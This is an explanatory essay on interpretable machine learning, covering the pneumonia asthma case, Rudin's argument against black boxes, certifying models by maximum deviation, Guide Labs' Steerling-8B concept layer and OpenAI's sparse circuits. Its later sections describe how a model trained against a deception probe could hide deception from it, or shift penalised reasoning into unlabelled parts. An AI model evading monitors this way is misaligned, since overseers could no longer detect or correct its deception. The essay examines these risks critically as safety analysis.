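*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which wrote its findings as rules, found that patients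 with a history of asthma were less likely to die. "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule," a member of the project recalled in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, yet they thought the pattern in the data was probably real.

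Asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. The models' inputs described patients' histories and test results but not the care they later received, so a model trained on them counts asthma as lowering the risk of death. A hospital that used such a model to decide on admissions might send asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

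The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, in which anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

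Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each *fⱼ* is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map for a pair of features. The age curve, for example, is at about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at age 86, so if nothing else differs, the older patient's odds of dying are nearly twice as high. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and 10 for pairs, and was slightly more accurate than the opaque models in the comparison. In the model, asthma lowered the predicted risk. A developer can redraw the asthma term so that asthma raises the risk, or delete the term. Deleting it doesn't shift the average prediction, because each term averages zero over the training data.

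Deleting the term removes the pattern from the model itself, which is what Varshney meant when he classed interpretable models as inherently safe design. A doctor has to choose a replacement value, because the data contain too little information about how asthmatics fare without intensive care to supply one. Caruana and colleagues report no trial of the edited model on patients.

In their model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected the same cause. The 1990s project missed both problems, although it also had readable models. Almost anyone would question the asthma rule, but other faults may look plausible, and experiments are needed to show whether readers usually notice them.

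Whether a pattern is a fault also depends on how people use the model. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthmatics who receive that care die less often. A hospital using the model to decide whom to admit has to repair it first.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models should replace opaque ones in decisions that seriously affect people's lives. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A program called CORELS produced an alternative from data on Broward County, Florida:

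1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

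share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list could take too long to be practical, but CORELS uses theorems to exclude most of them and solved this problem in under a minute.

Rudin gives several reasons to prefer the short list. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-entry forms will contain a mistake. A judge who can read the rule can also see what it omits. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Adding a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model doesn't solve the problem, because people then have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

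She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how they arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula with 130 factors was little more accurate than three rules, but not that three rules match the best machine learning. For evidence of that, Rudin relies on other studies, in which readable and standard methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

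A readable rule may still be a bad one. This list predicts arrests, which depend on police activity as well as crime, and it flags every man aged 18 to 20. Defendants can at least see these flaws and object to them.

Rudin suggests that governments could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. She concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, that many organisations lack analysts who can build them, and that companies may earn less from them. She adds that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

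### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables of features that people understand, where she says there is often no significant difference in accuracy once the data are carefully prepared. In the most direct recent reply, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared additive models with four types of opaque model on 13 datasets. Kumar (2026) makes another comparison in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, which concerns ground that slides sideways in an earthquake. The table lists their results alongside those of Caruana and colleagues and the ventilator study by Jia and colleagues.

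| Task | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (AUC) | Additive model with pairs: 0.858 | Boosting, which combines many simple models: 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (AUC) | Additive model with pairs: 0.7833 | Boosting: 0.7835 |
| 13 datasets (average AUC) | Additive model without pairs: 0.900 | Average of four types: 0.917 |
| Readiness to come off a ventilator (AUC) | Logistic regression: 0.827 | Neural network: 0.923 |
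| Sideways ground movement (accuracy) | Additive model: 80.1% | Boosted trees: 82.5% |

The readable models score between 0 and almost 0.1 lower than the opaque ones. A difference between 0.900 and 0.917 means that the opaque models rank about 17 more of every 1,000 random pairs correctly. Selbæk and Hammer write that their results are some evidence against Rudin's claim but don't settle it, since the dispute is also about whether people can audit and contest decisions. They attribute the gap to interactions between features. Adding terms for pairs of features, as Caruana and colleagues did, might close some of it. Rudin would probably object to the ventilator comparison, because she considers it unfair to compare old, simple readable models with a modern neural network.

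If one readable method is inaccurate on a task, another may still be accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best at predicting a number. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that aim for very short models took considerably longer to train. These results favour Rudin's weaker proposal, because it is hard to know how much accuracy a readable model would lose on a particular task until someone has tried several methods.

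Opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on 51 datasets by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance to handle many different tables, take the top places. The best is rated 1,883, against 1,483 for a tuned ensemble of LightGBM models, a popular kind of boosted tree. Under the usual Elo formula, a 400-point lead means winning about 10 of 11 comparisons. Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much, so the practical gain may be small.

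Some researchers try to make these new models partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents KernelICL, which predicts using a weighted average of the training examples' outcomes and shows the weights. It reached 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the opaque version. A loan officer could see which past applicants counted most towards a decision. But a neural network still determines which applicants count as similar, and the weights don't show how.

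Much of the evidence that readable models lose little accuracy comes from additive models with dozens or thousands of terms. A model short enough to remember may lose more, as the mortgage study below suggests.

### Measuring the largest disagreement

Varshney's original argument did not include a way to measure how much safer a readable model is. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022), which Varshney co-wrote, proposes comparing the model *f* with a reference model *f₀* that people already regard as safe. The reference model might be a medical score that doctors have used for decades, a readable model that experts have checked, or an earlier version of the product with a long record of use.

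They also choose a certification set *C*, which should contain every input the model could conceivably meet, however unlikely. For a medical model it might include a body temperature of 27°C. The maximum deviation is the largest gap between the two models anywhere in that set:

maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

*D* measures the gap, for example as the difference between two predicted probabilities. Suppose both models predict a patient's risk from age alone. The new model predicts a risk of 0.10 for patients under 40, 0.35 for those aged 40 to 69, and 0.05 at 70 and over. The reference model predicts 0.15 for patients under 60 and 0.60 at 60 and over.

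| Age | New model | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 40 to 59 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 60 to 69 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 70 and over | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The maximum deviation is 0.55, for patients aged 70 and over. A test on a typical sample might miss it. If 90 of 100 test patients were under 40, five were 40 to 59, four were 60 to 69 and one was 70 or over, the average deviation would be 0.07. The maximum deviation doesn't depend on how many older patients there are.

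The calculation is exact for decision trees because a tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same output. In the example, the new model has three leaves and the reference has two, so there are six possible pairs. The leaves overlap in only four of them, which are the rows of the table. Every possible input falls into one of the overlapping pairs, so a program can cover all inputs by checking each of those pairs.

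An additive model without pair terms allows a different shortcut for finding its largest gap from a reference tree. The tree's output is constant within each leaf, so the largest gap there occurs where the additive model's output is highest or lowest. If each feature can vary independently, the highest output is the sum of the highest points on the separate feature curves within the leaf. With 20 features of 10 values each, there are 10²⁰ possible inputs, but a program needs to look up only 200 values for each leaf. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly shows that verifying a property of an additive model reduces to one check per feature.

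This shortcut would not apply directly to the pneumonia model, because its pair terms let a feature appear in more than one term. The shortcut also requires each curve to be easy to search. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies additive models in which each curve is a neural network, and proves that for continuous inputs, finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a given prediction is computationally hard.

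A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the outputs of many trees. Its prediction depends on one leaf from every tree, and with 100 trees of eight leaves each there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Many can't occur because their leaves don't overlap, but the rest may still be too many to check. Wei and colleagues' program therefore builds combinations one tree at a time. Each complete combination gives a gap that occurs, so the maximum gap is at least that large. For an unfinished combination, the program takes the worst leaf from each remaining tree that overlaps the combination so far, even if those leaves don't overlap each other, which gives an upper limit. When the program stops, after two hours in their experiments, the true maximum lies between the two limits.

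A model that is harder to check isn't necessarily more dangerous. When Wei and colleagues added trees to a random forest in one experiment on census income records, the upper limit for the forest fell. They left neural networks to future work. A readable approximation of a network would help only if someone proved that it stays close to the network across the whole certification set. Wei and colleagues knew of no post-hoc method that proves this.

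### The mortgage case study

Wei and colleagues tried the method on US mortgage applications from 2018. They imagined that a lender's experts had approved a decision tree with eight leaves and that the lender now wanted a more accurate model. Because lenders had approved nearly 93% of the applications, Wei and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on approved and on denied applications. The tree scored 70.9%, with an AUC of 0.750. Additive models, which are also readable, did somewhat better, scoring up to 72.3% with an AUC of 0.800.

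The certification set contained the applicants in the test data and all inputs within a chosen distance of them. The additive model's largest gap was greater on this set than on the test applicants alone, so testing only on real applicants would have understated the disagreement.

The additive model was most favourable, compared with the tree, to a group of applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. The tree gave them a low chance of approval, but they had all requested a preapproval, which the additive model weighted heavily. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might follow the tree and continue to reject these applicants.

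The largest gap in the other direction was in a leaf where the tree gives every applicant a 0.652 chance of approval. The additive model gave a much lower chance to an applicant who earned at most $28,500 and wanted to borrow the full value of a $120,000 home. An expert might prefer the additive model in this case, since it distinguishes between applicants whom the tree groups together. In the census data, the method also produced an odd dip in one curve for people reporting capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, which may be an artefact.

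These examples show that the method can point an expert to a few cases worth examining. But the experts in the mortgage study were imaginary, so it is unknown whether real experts would judge the cases correctly.

### What the number guarantees

A small maximum deviation guarantees that the new model stays close to the reference on every input in the certification set. The new model's safety therefore depends on how safe the reference is. If both models had learned from the pneumonia records that asthma lowers the risk, the maximum deviation could be zero even though both would endanger asthmatics. Wei and colleagues warn that a developer could deliberately choose a reference that hides a model's faults.

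The outcome the models predict may also be a poor measure of harm. The mortgage data record whether a lender approved the application, not whether the borrower could repay. A model that predicts these decisions perfectly would repeat every mistake the lenders made, and comparing it with a reference trained on the same decisions wouldn't reveal them.

A large gap doesn't prove that the new model is dangerous. In the age example, the new model might wrongly predict low risk for older patients because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, as with asthma. Or a new treatment might have made the reference out of date, in which case the gap of 0.55 reflects an improvement. Some large gaps may also occur only for combinations of features that no real person has. The shortcut for additive models lets every feature vary independently, so the certification set can include a person listed as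 both female and a husband.

Developers can check a model against explicit safety rules instead of a reference model. Kumar checked four rules using records of 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. One rule required that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk. Another required a prediction of no movement wherever the groundwater was more than 5 metres deep. The other two covered weakly shaken sites far from any open slope or bank, and one of these applied only to nearly flat ground. A program called an SMT solver treats the model and a rule as logical formulas, and either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists.

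The additive model broke all four rules, even though it used only four features. The boosted-tree model also broke all four. The solver could check both models exactly, so a model that is hard to read can still allow a proof if it has few features. When Kumar constrained every curve in the additive model to follow the physically expected direction, the model satisfied three rules and narrowly failed the groundwater rule. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 67.2%, compared with about 58% for a model that always predicts no movement. None of the 33 versions Kumar tested satisfied every rule with an accuracy above 80%.

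Most of the accuracy lost here came from enforcing the rules, since readability alone lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. The violations also show that someone who inspects one curve at a time can miss a fault that appears only when several contributions add up. Test data may not reveal such a fault either, because only four of the recorded sites were both far from a slope or bank and weakly shaken.

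### Readable in name only

A developer may call a model readable because of its type, even when nobody can read that particular model. Several signs should make a buyer doubt the claim.

- The model has hundreds of terms. The model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict returns to hospital had 4,456. Instead of examining it in full, they showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and by that standard even the 56 terms of the pneumonia model are too many to consider together.
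- Nobody can explain what a feature means. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. A reader who didn't know this would misunderstand the curve. The problem is worse when the features are themselves the output of a neural network.
- The curves change when developers retrain the model. If two blood tests always rise and fall together, one model may attribute the danger to the first test and another to the second, with the same predictions. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which they knew which features directly affected the outcome. Replacing one of these with a correlated feature that had no direct effect barely changed the error, from 0.528 to 0.539. They urge restraint in calling such models suitable for safety-critical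 uses.
- The people affected can't see the rule because its owner keeps it secret, as with COMPAS.
- The developer can't name anything that a reader has found and changed, whereas the IBM team and the pneumonia researchers could.

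## Language models built to be interpretable

A large language model has billions of parameters, so nobody can read it in full as doctors could read the pneumonia model. Some developers instead train a model so that part of it becomes readable. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model of this kind. The company's release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says the model "can explain every token it produces", a token being a word or part of one. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), is more careful. It offers exact answers to particular questions about an output and does not claim "that the entire model is human-understandable".

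### How Steerling-8B splits its internal state

Guide Labs began by labelling the training text. A language model from the company Mistral tagged 44 million short passages with their topics, purpose and tone. Software then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and the Mistral model named the remaining groups. This produced 33,732 labelled concepts, such as "infant feeding nutrition" and "blockchain-based digital assets". A smaller model trained on these results labelled the full training text, about 11 billion passages.

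Steerling-8B learns to fill in words hidden during training. At each position in the text, its layers produce an internal state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model sends its internal state straight to its output layer, but Steerling-8B first splits *h* into three parts.

1. A small network estimates how active each labelled concept is, from 0 to 1. Every concept has its own direction, which is also a list of 4,096 numbers. The labelled part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation.
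2. A second small network does the same for 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the model develops during training without any labels.
3. The remainder is whatever is left of *h* after subtracting the other two parts.

In symbols, with activations *k* and *u*, directions *K* and *U*, and remainder ε:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The output layer is linear. It scores each candidate token *y* by multiplying *h* by a fixed list of weights *W_y* and adding up the results, so the score splits in the same way:

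score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

After the last stage of training, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts are active at any position. To see why the model favoured a token, a reader therefore has to examine at most 160 concept contributions, plus the remainder.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives the word "lawyer" a score of 2.5.

| Part | Contribution | Share of the score |
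|---|---|---|
| Labelled concepts | 1.2 | 48% |
| Discovered concepts | 0.5 | 20% |
| Remainder | 0.8 | 32% |

Only 48% of this score comes from named concepts. A developer who also counted discovered concepts could truthfully report that 68% of it came from concepts. Someone could study a discovered concept and name it later, but the name would be a post-hoc explanation and would need the same evidence as any other.

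### What the exact sum leaves open

The three contributions would add up to the score of 2.5 even if the concept activations were random numbers, because the remainder would make up the difference. The split is informative only if training has made the activations represent the concepts they are labeled with.

The sum also doesn't show why a concept became active. If "tenant-landlord legal relations" adds 0.9 to the score for "lawyer", a reader can't tell whether the model reacted to the word "lease" or to the writer's name. That reaction takes place in the 32 layers before the split, which are as opaque as those of any other language model. Guide Labs partly addresses this by estimating how much each word of the prompt affected the output, compared with hiding that word. This may identify the influential words, but it doesn't show what the layers did with them.

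The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its output. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a post on Guide Labs' website, describes these as the documents that "shaped" the output. Guide Labs withdraws that claim in the technical report, writing that the method finds similar passages but does not show that they influenced the model.

Guide Labs partly tested whether the labels fit by asking human annotators. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written labels averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and decoys taken from related concepts 2.72 or less.

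This is good evidence that the labels suit the text, but it doesn't show that the activations inside Steerling-8B track the same topics. To check that, Guide Labs listed the tokens that each concept favours most and had the Mistral model that wrote the labels rate how well the tokens matched them. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A rating by people or by an unrelated model would be more convincing.

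### How much of the output has a name

The technical report measures how much of the output comes from concepts:

concept share = (|labelled| + |discovered|) / (|labelled| + |discovered| + |remainder|)

The share averaged 0.876 on text the model had not seen in training. The formula ignores signs, so contributions that cancel each other out still count in full. More importantly, it combines labelled and discovered concepts, and the report gives no separate figure for the labelled ones, whose share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.876. Guide Labs trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled ones leave out, so the combined share could be high even if the labelled concepts contribute little.

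The model includes a remainder because an earlier design without one performed worse. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described that design two months before the release. In it, only the two concept parts reached the output layer. When Guide Labs later compared the designs in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the version without a remainder scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, and the version with one scored 36%. However, deleting the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to the Guide Labs announcement. That suggests the final model relies on it little, but again doesn't separate the contribution of labelled concepts from that of discovered ones.

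Guide Labs argues that making a model this readable reduces its ability only slightly. It trained small models with and without the concept layer and found a modest performance gap that did not widen as the models grew. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the technical report, adds that the layer makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. But the largest of the paired training runs used about 1/250 of the computing power that went into Steerling-8B, and the company reports no version of Steerling-8B trained without the layer, so the performance gap at 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6, while six other open models of similar size, all trained with at least twice the computing power, average between 48.2 and 67.3.

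### Concept leakage

A concept leaks when its activation carries information that its label doesn't describe. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. If a company used such a model to assess job applications, the breakdown might show that "sports" added 0.4 to an applicant's score. The figure would be correct, because deleting the concept would lower the score by 0.4. But the breakdown would not show that part of the 0.4 came from the applicant being a man.

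Leakage occurs because training rewards activations both for matching the labels and for carrying any information that helps predict the text. An activation can take any value between 0 and 1, so a model could set "sports" to 0.95 for passages about men and 0.90 for passages about women. Both values count as a correct detection of sports, and the output layer can use the difference to predict pronouns.

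The labels themselves leave room for this. They record that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so training compares each label with the estimated chance that the concept is active at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

Two tokens with activations of 0.5 each give a chance of 0.75, as does a single token with an activation of 0.75. The model can produce different patterns that give the same chance, and which one it produces could encode other information.

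To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaces the model's activations with the true labels during much of the training. The output layer then can't learn to depend on extra information, because the labels contain none. In a trial with small models, phasing out the replacement resulted in a label-match rating of about 2.6 instead of 3.7. However, a model in use has no true labels, so Guide Labs still phased out the replacement in the last stage of training Steerling-8B. The rating was 3.73 before the phase-out and 3.77 after.

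That is reassuring, but none of the report's four interpretability measures directly tests for leakage. A direct test would check whether, across many passages with the same labels, the activation of "sports" predicts the gender of the people in them.

### Suppressing harmful concepts

Because the output layer is linear, software can delete a concept's contribution while the model is running. In the invented example, deleting the 0.9 contributed by "tenant-landlord legal relations" would lower the score for "lawyer" from 2.5 to 1.6. The software has to hold the remainder fixed, because recalculating it after the deletion would restore the missing 0.9 and leave the score unchanged.

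Deleting a concept can also have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept about publishing, the model became more likely to produce unrelated tokens that the concept had suppressed, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The company now subtracts a concept only from the tokens that the concept makes more likely.

Guide Labs' main safety result comes from *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). The company tested prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from WildGuard, a public dataset, and the unmodified model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. The rate fell to 29% after Guide Labs suppressed the concepts it considered responsible and copied in the pattern of concept activations that goes with the reply "I cannot help with that". According to the company, this was a bigger improvement than fine-tuning a different model, LLaMA-8B, on 10,000 corrective examples.

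The test's design makes this result hard to interpret. A program that refused every prompt would score 0% without any interpretability, and Guide Labs reports no results on harmless prompts to show that the model still answers them. It also doesn't give the number of prompts or separate the effect of suppressing concepts from the effect of copying in a refusal. The comparison with fine-tuning involves two different models, which may have differed in other ways. Even with the intervention, the model gave harmful answers to nearly three in ten prompts.

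Suppression is also not inherently safe design, because the model still contains what it learned about explosives.

Guide Labs has published more detail on adding concepts than on suppressing them. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates suppression only with examples, but it tests adding 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. The chosen topic usually became more prominent, while the quality of the text fell by 16%. The technical report compares adding a concept with describing it in the prompt. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2, and Guide Labs combined the two ratings into one score. Before the last stage of training, describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.156 and adding it scored 1.020. Roughly a third of the concepts did not respond at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically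 to respond to added concepts, which raised the score for adding a concept to 1.148.

The most informative outside test is less favourable. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases. Doctors had judged 144 of them hazardous, and the model recognised 51 of those. The researchers then tried to correct its mistakes on the cases that a doctor had written for the study, where it had missed 85 hazards and caught 47. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set their activations to various levels. As a control, they did the same with random concepts. The table shows the results of setting the activations to zero, the most successful of the fixed levels they tried.

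| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Caught hazards lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the hazard | 17 | 25 |
| Random | 26 | 29 |

The chosen concepts did no better than random ones, and both interventions lost more correct answers in proportion than they gained. Oddly, switching off concepts linked to a hazard also worked better than switching them on. Most of the changes probably came from a general disturbance of the model's answers rather than from corrections.

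The study has its own limits. Basu and colleagues describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, although only about 8% are. They chose concepts by a statistical rule rather than by reading the labels, and they used keywords to decide whether an answer recognised a hazard. Medical triage is also harder than avoiding a topic. The results therefore don't refute the fall from 80% to 29%, but no outside group appears to have reproduced that fall. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* redraws the model's architecture as a diagram but doesn't test the company's results.

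### Making the connections readable

Steerling-8B's concept layer leaves the earlier layers opaque. OpenAI tried to make such layers readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each artificial neuron connects to many others. OpenAI forced most connection weights to zero during training, so each neuron kept only a few connections. It then chose simple tasks in computer code, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark, and for each one deleted every part of the network that the task didn't need.

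The remaining circuits were often small enough to follow. In the quotation mark task, one neuron detects that a quotation has opened and another registers whether the mark is single or double. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The researchers checked that this small circuit could do the task alone and that the full network failed without it. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label because it covers how the network reached its answer as well as the final output.

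These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the team had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits also cover individual tasks that the researchers selected, so someone who understands the circuit for quotation marks learns little from it about the rest of the network.

### Training on an interpretability signal

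Guide Labs and OpenAI built readability into the structure of their networks. Goodfire, another interpretability company, wants to use interpretability tools to control what an ordinary network learns. It describes this approach, which it calls "intentional design", in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

The essay's example is a text that solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the network's internal state into features and gives each a label. For each feature *f*, it then estimates how strongly the text would change that feature:

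effect on f = average over tokens of a_f × (v_f · g)

Here *a_f* is the feature's activation, *v_f* is its direction, and *g* is the gradient, which shows how training would change the internal state. A developer, or another language model following written principles, could review the resulting list and choose to keep the maths and leave out the pirate talk. Goodfire argues that this is better than the current practice of guessing what a dataset will teach, training on it, and hoping that later tests catch any surprises.

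Critics object that training against an interpretability tool may destroy the tool's value. Suppose a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, detects deception, and training penalises the model whenever the probe fires. The model can lower the penalty equally well by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way that the probe misses. If the second change is easier to learn, the developer ends up with a deceptive model and a probe that doesn't detect the deception. Some writers on AI safety call training against such tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". Choosing among labelled features doesn't obviously solve the problem, since unwanted learning could shift to parts of the network that have no labels or misleading ones.

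Goodfire agrees that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way, and that deleting the pirate features from the gradient also fails, because the model learns the same thing another way, but says better methods avoid the problem. In its main example, a probe for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) supplies the reward during training, but it reads a frozen copy of the model instead of the model being trained. The model being trained therefore can't evade the probe by rearranging its own internal state. Goodfire reports that the method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

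This is evidence that the failure isn't inevitable, but the essay describes the work as forthcoming and gives no error rates. The frozen copy also doesn't fully prevent the failure, because the model could learn to write false statements that the copy fails to detect. And hallucination is a relatively easy case, since people can check many factual statements independently. Checking whether a model had stopped deceiving them or had become better at it would be much harder.

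Human compassion is another argument in favour. People seem to feel an innate reward when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, and compassion doesn't usually wear off with age. A reward that depends on internal beliefs can therefore be stable in at least one kind of learner. Nobody yet knows how to reproduce that stability in a language model.

Goodfire also proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing, as developers do with data. The training tools would have to use little compute, while the testing tools could be slow and thorough. Goodfire acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and will work less well if all the tools rely on the same assumption, because a model that evades one might evade the others.

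The dispute also affects Steerling-8B. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The objection is only partly right. The concepts do contribute to the output, and training gives the model no incentive to hide a topic such as explosives, because it rewards correct labels and doesn't penalise mentioning the topic. That would change if a developer penalised certain concepts. Guide Labs suggests something close to this as future work, with rewards that depend on which concepts a model uses to decide. A model trained that way could score well by moving the penalised reasoning into its discovered concepts or its remainder.

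### Checks to ask for

A buyer or regulator who hears that a language model is interpretable by design can ask the developer for the following.

- The share of the output that comes from labelled concepts alone, measured on the kind of text the buyer will use.
- The model's performance when the developer deletes the remainder, and again when it deletes the discovered concepts too.
- A leakage test for sensitive information such as gender or ethnicity, on passages that have the same labels.
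- A comparison of suppressing the concepts held responsible for a fault with suppressing the same number of random ones. It should count good answers lost as well as bad answers prevented, include harmless prompts, and show whether a plain instruction in the prompt works as well.
- Ratings from people, or from a model that had no part in writing the labels.
- A list of every interpretability signal used in training, and results from a different kind of tool that the developer kept out of training.
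- Access for outsiders to repeat the tests. Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B's weights, which is how Basu and colleagues could test it without relying on the company's own results.

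## Checking explanations made after training

If an explanation matches 99% of a model's decisions, then out of every million decisions, the model makes 10,000 by some other rule that the explanation doesn't describe. A fault that harms 500 people in a million could lie entirely within those 10,000 decisions.

Most models in use are opaque, so their developers can offer only post-hoc explanations. A buyer needs to know whether such an explanation is true of the model and complete enough to rule out the hazard named in the safety claim.

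Comparing an explanation's answers with its model's on a sample cannot show that the two always agree, or that they agree for the same reasons. If testers find no disagreement in 3,000 random cases, they can be about 95% confident that the two disagree less than 0.1% of the time. That still allows up to 1,000 unexplained decisions in a million. The two can also give the same answer for different reasons. A lender's network might rely on postcodes while the explanation mentions only income. In a town where rich and poor live apart, they would nearly always agree, but they would disagree about a well-paid applicant from a poor district.

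*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, proposes judging explanations on five qualities. In the University of Oxford's summary, these are how accurately an explanation identifies the process behind a behaviour, how completely it explains the behaviour, whether the findings stay consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. A false explanation can be easy to understand, so testers need to check accuracy separately. They can scramble the model, plant a known flaw in it, or use the explanation to predict what a change to the model will do.

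### Scrambling the model

An explanation that describes a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and redrew the maps as they went. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so a faithful map should have changed too.

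Some methods passed, but the maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the network's upper layers, and they still outlined the object. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar pictures. People had presumably found such maps convincing because the maps outlined the bird they could see in the photograph.

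Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. A method that reported the average of all the weights would also pass.

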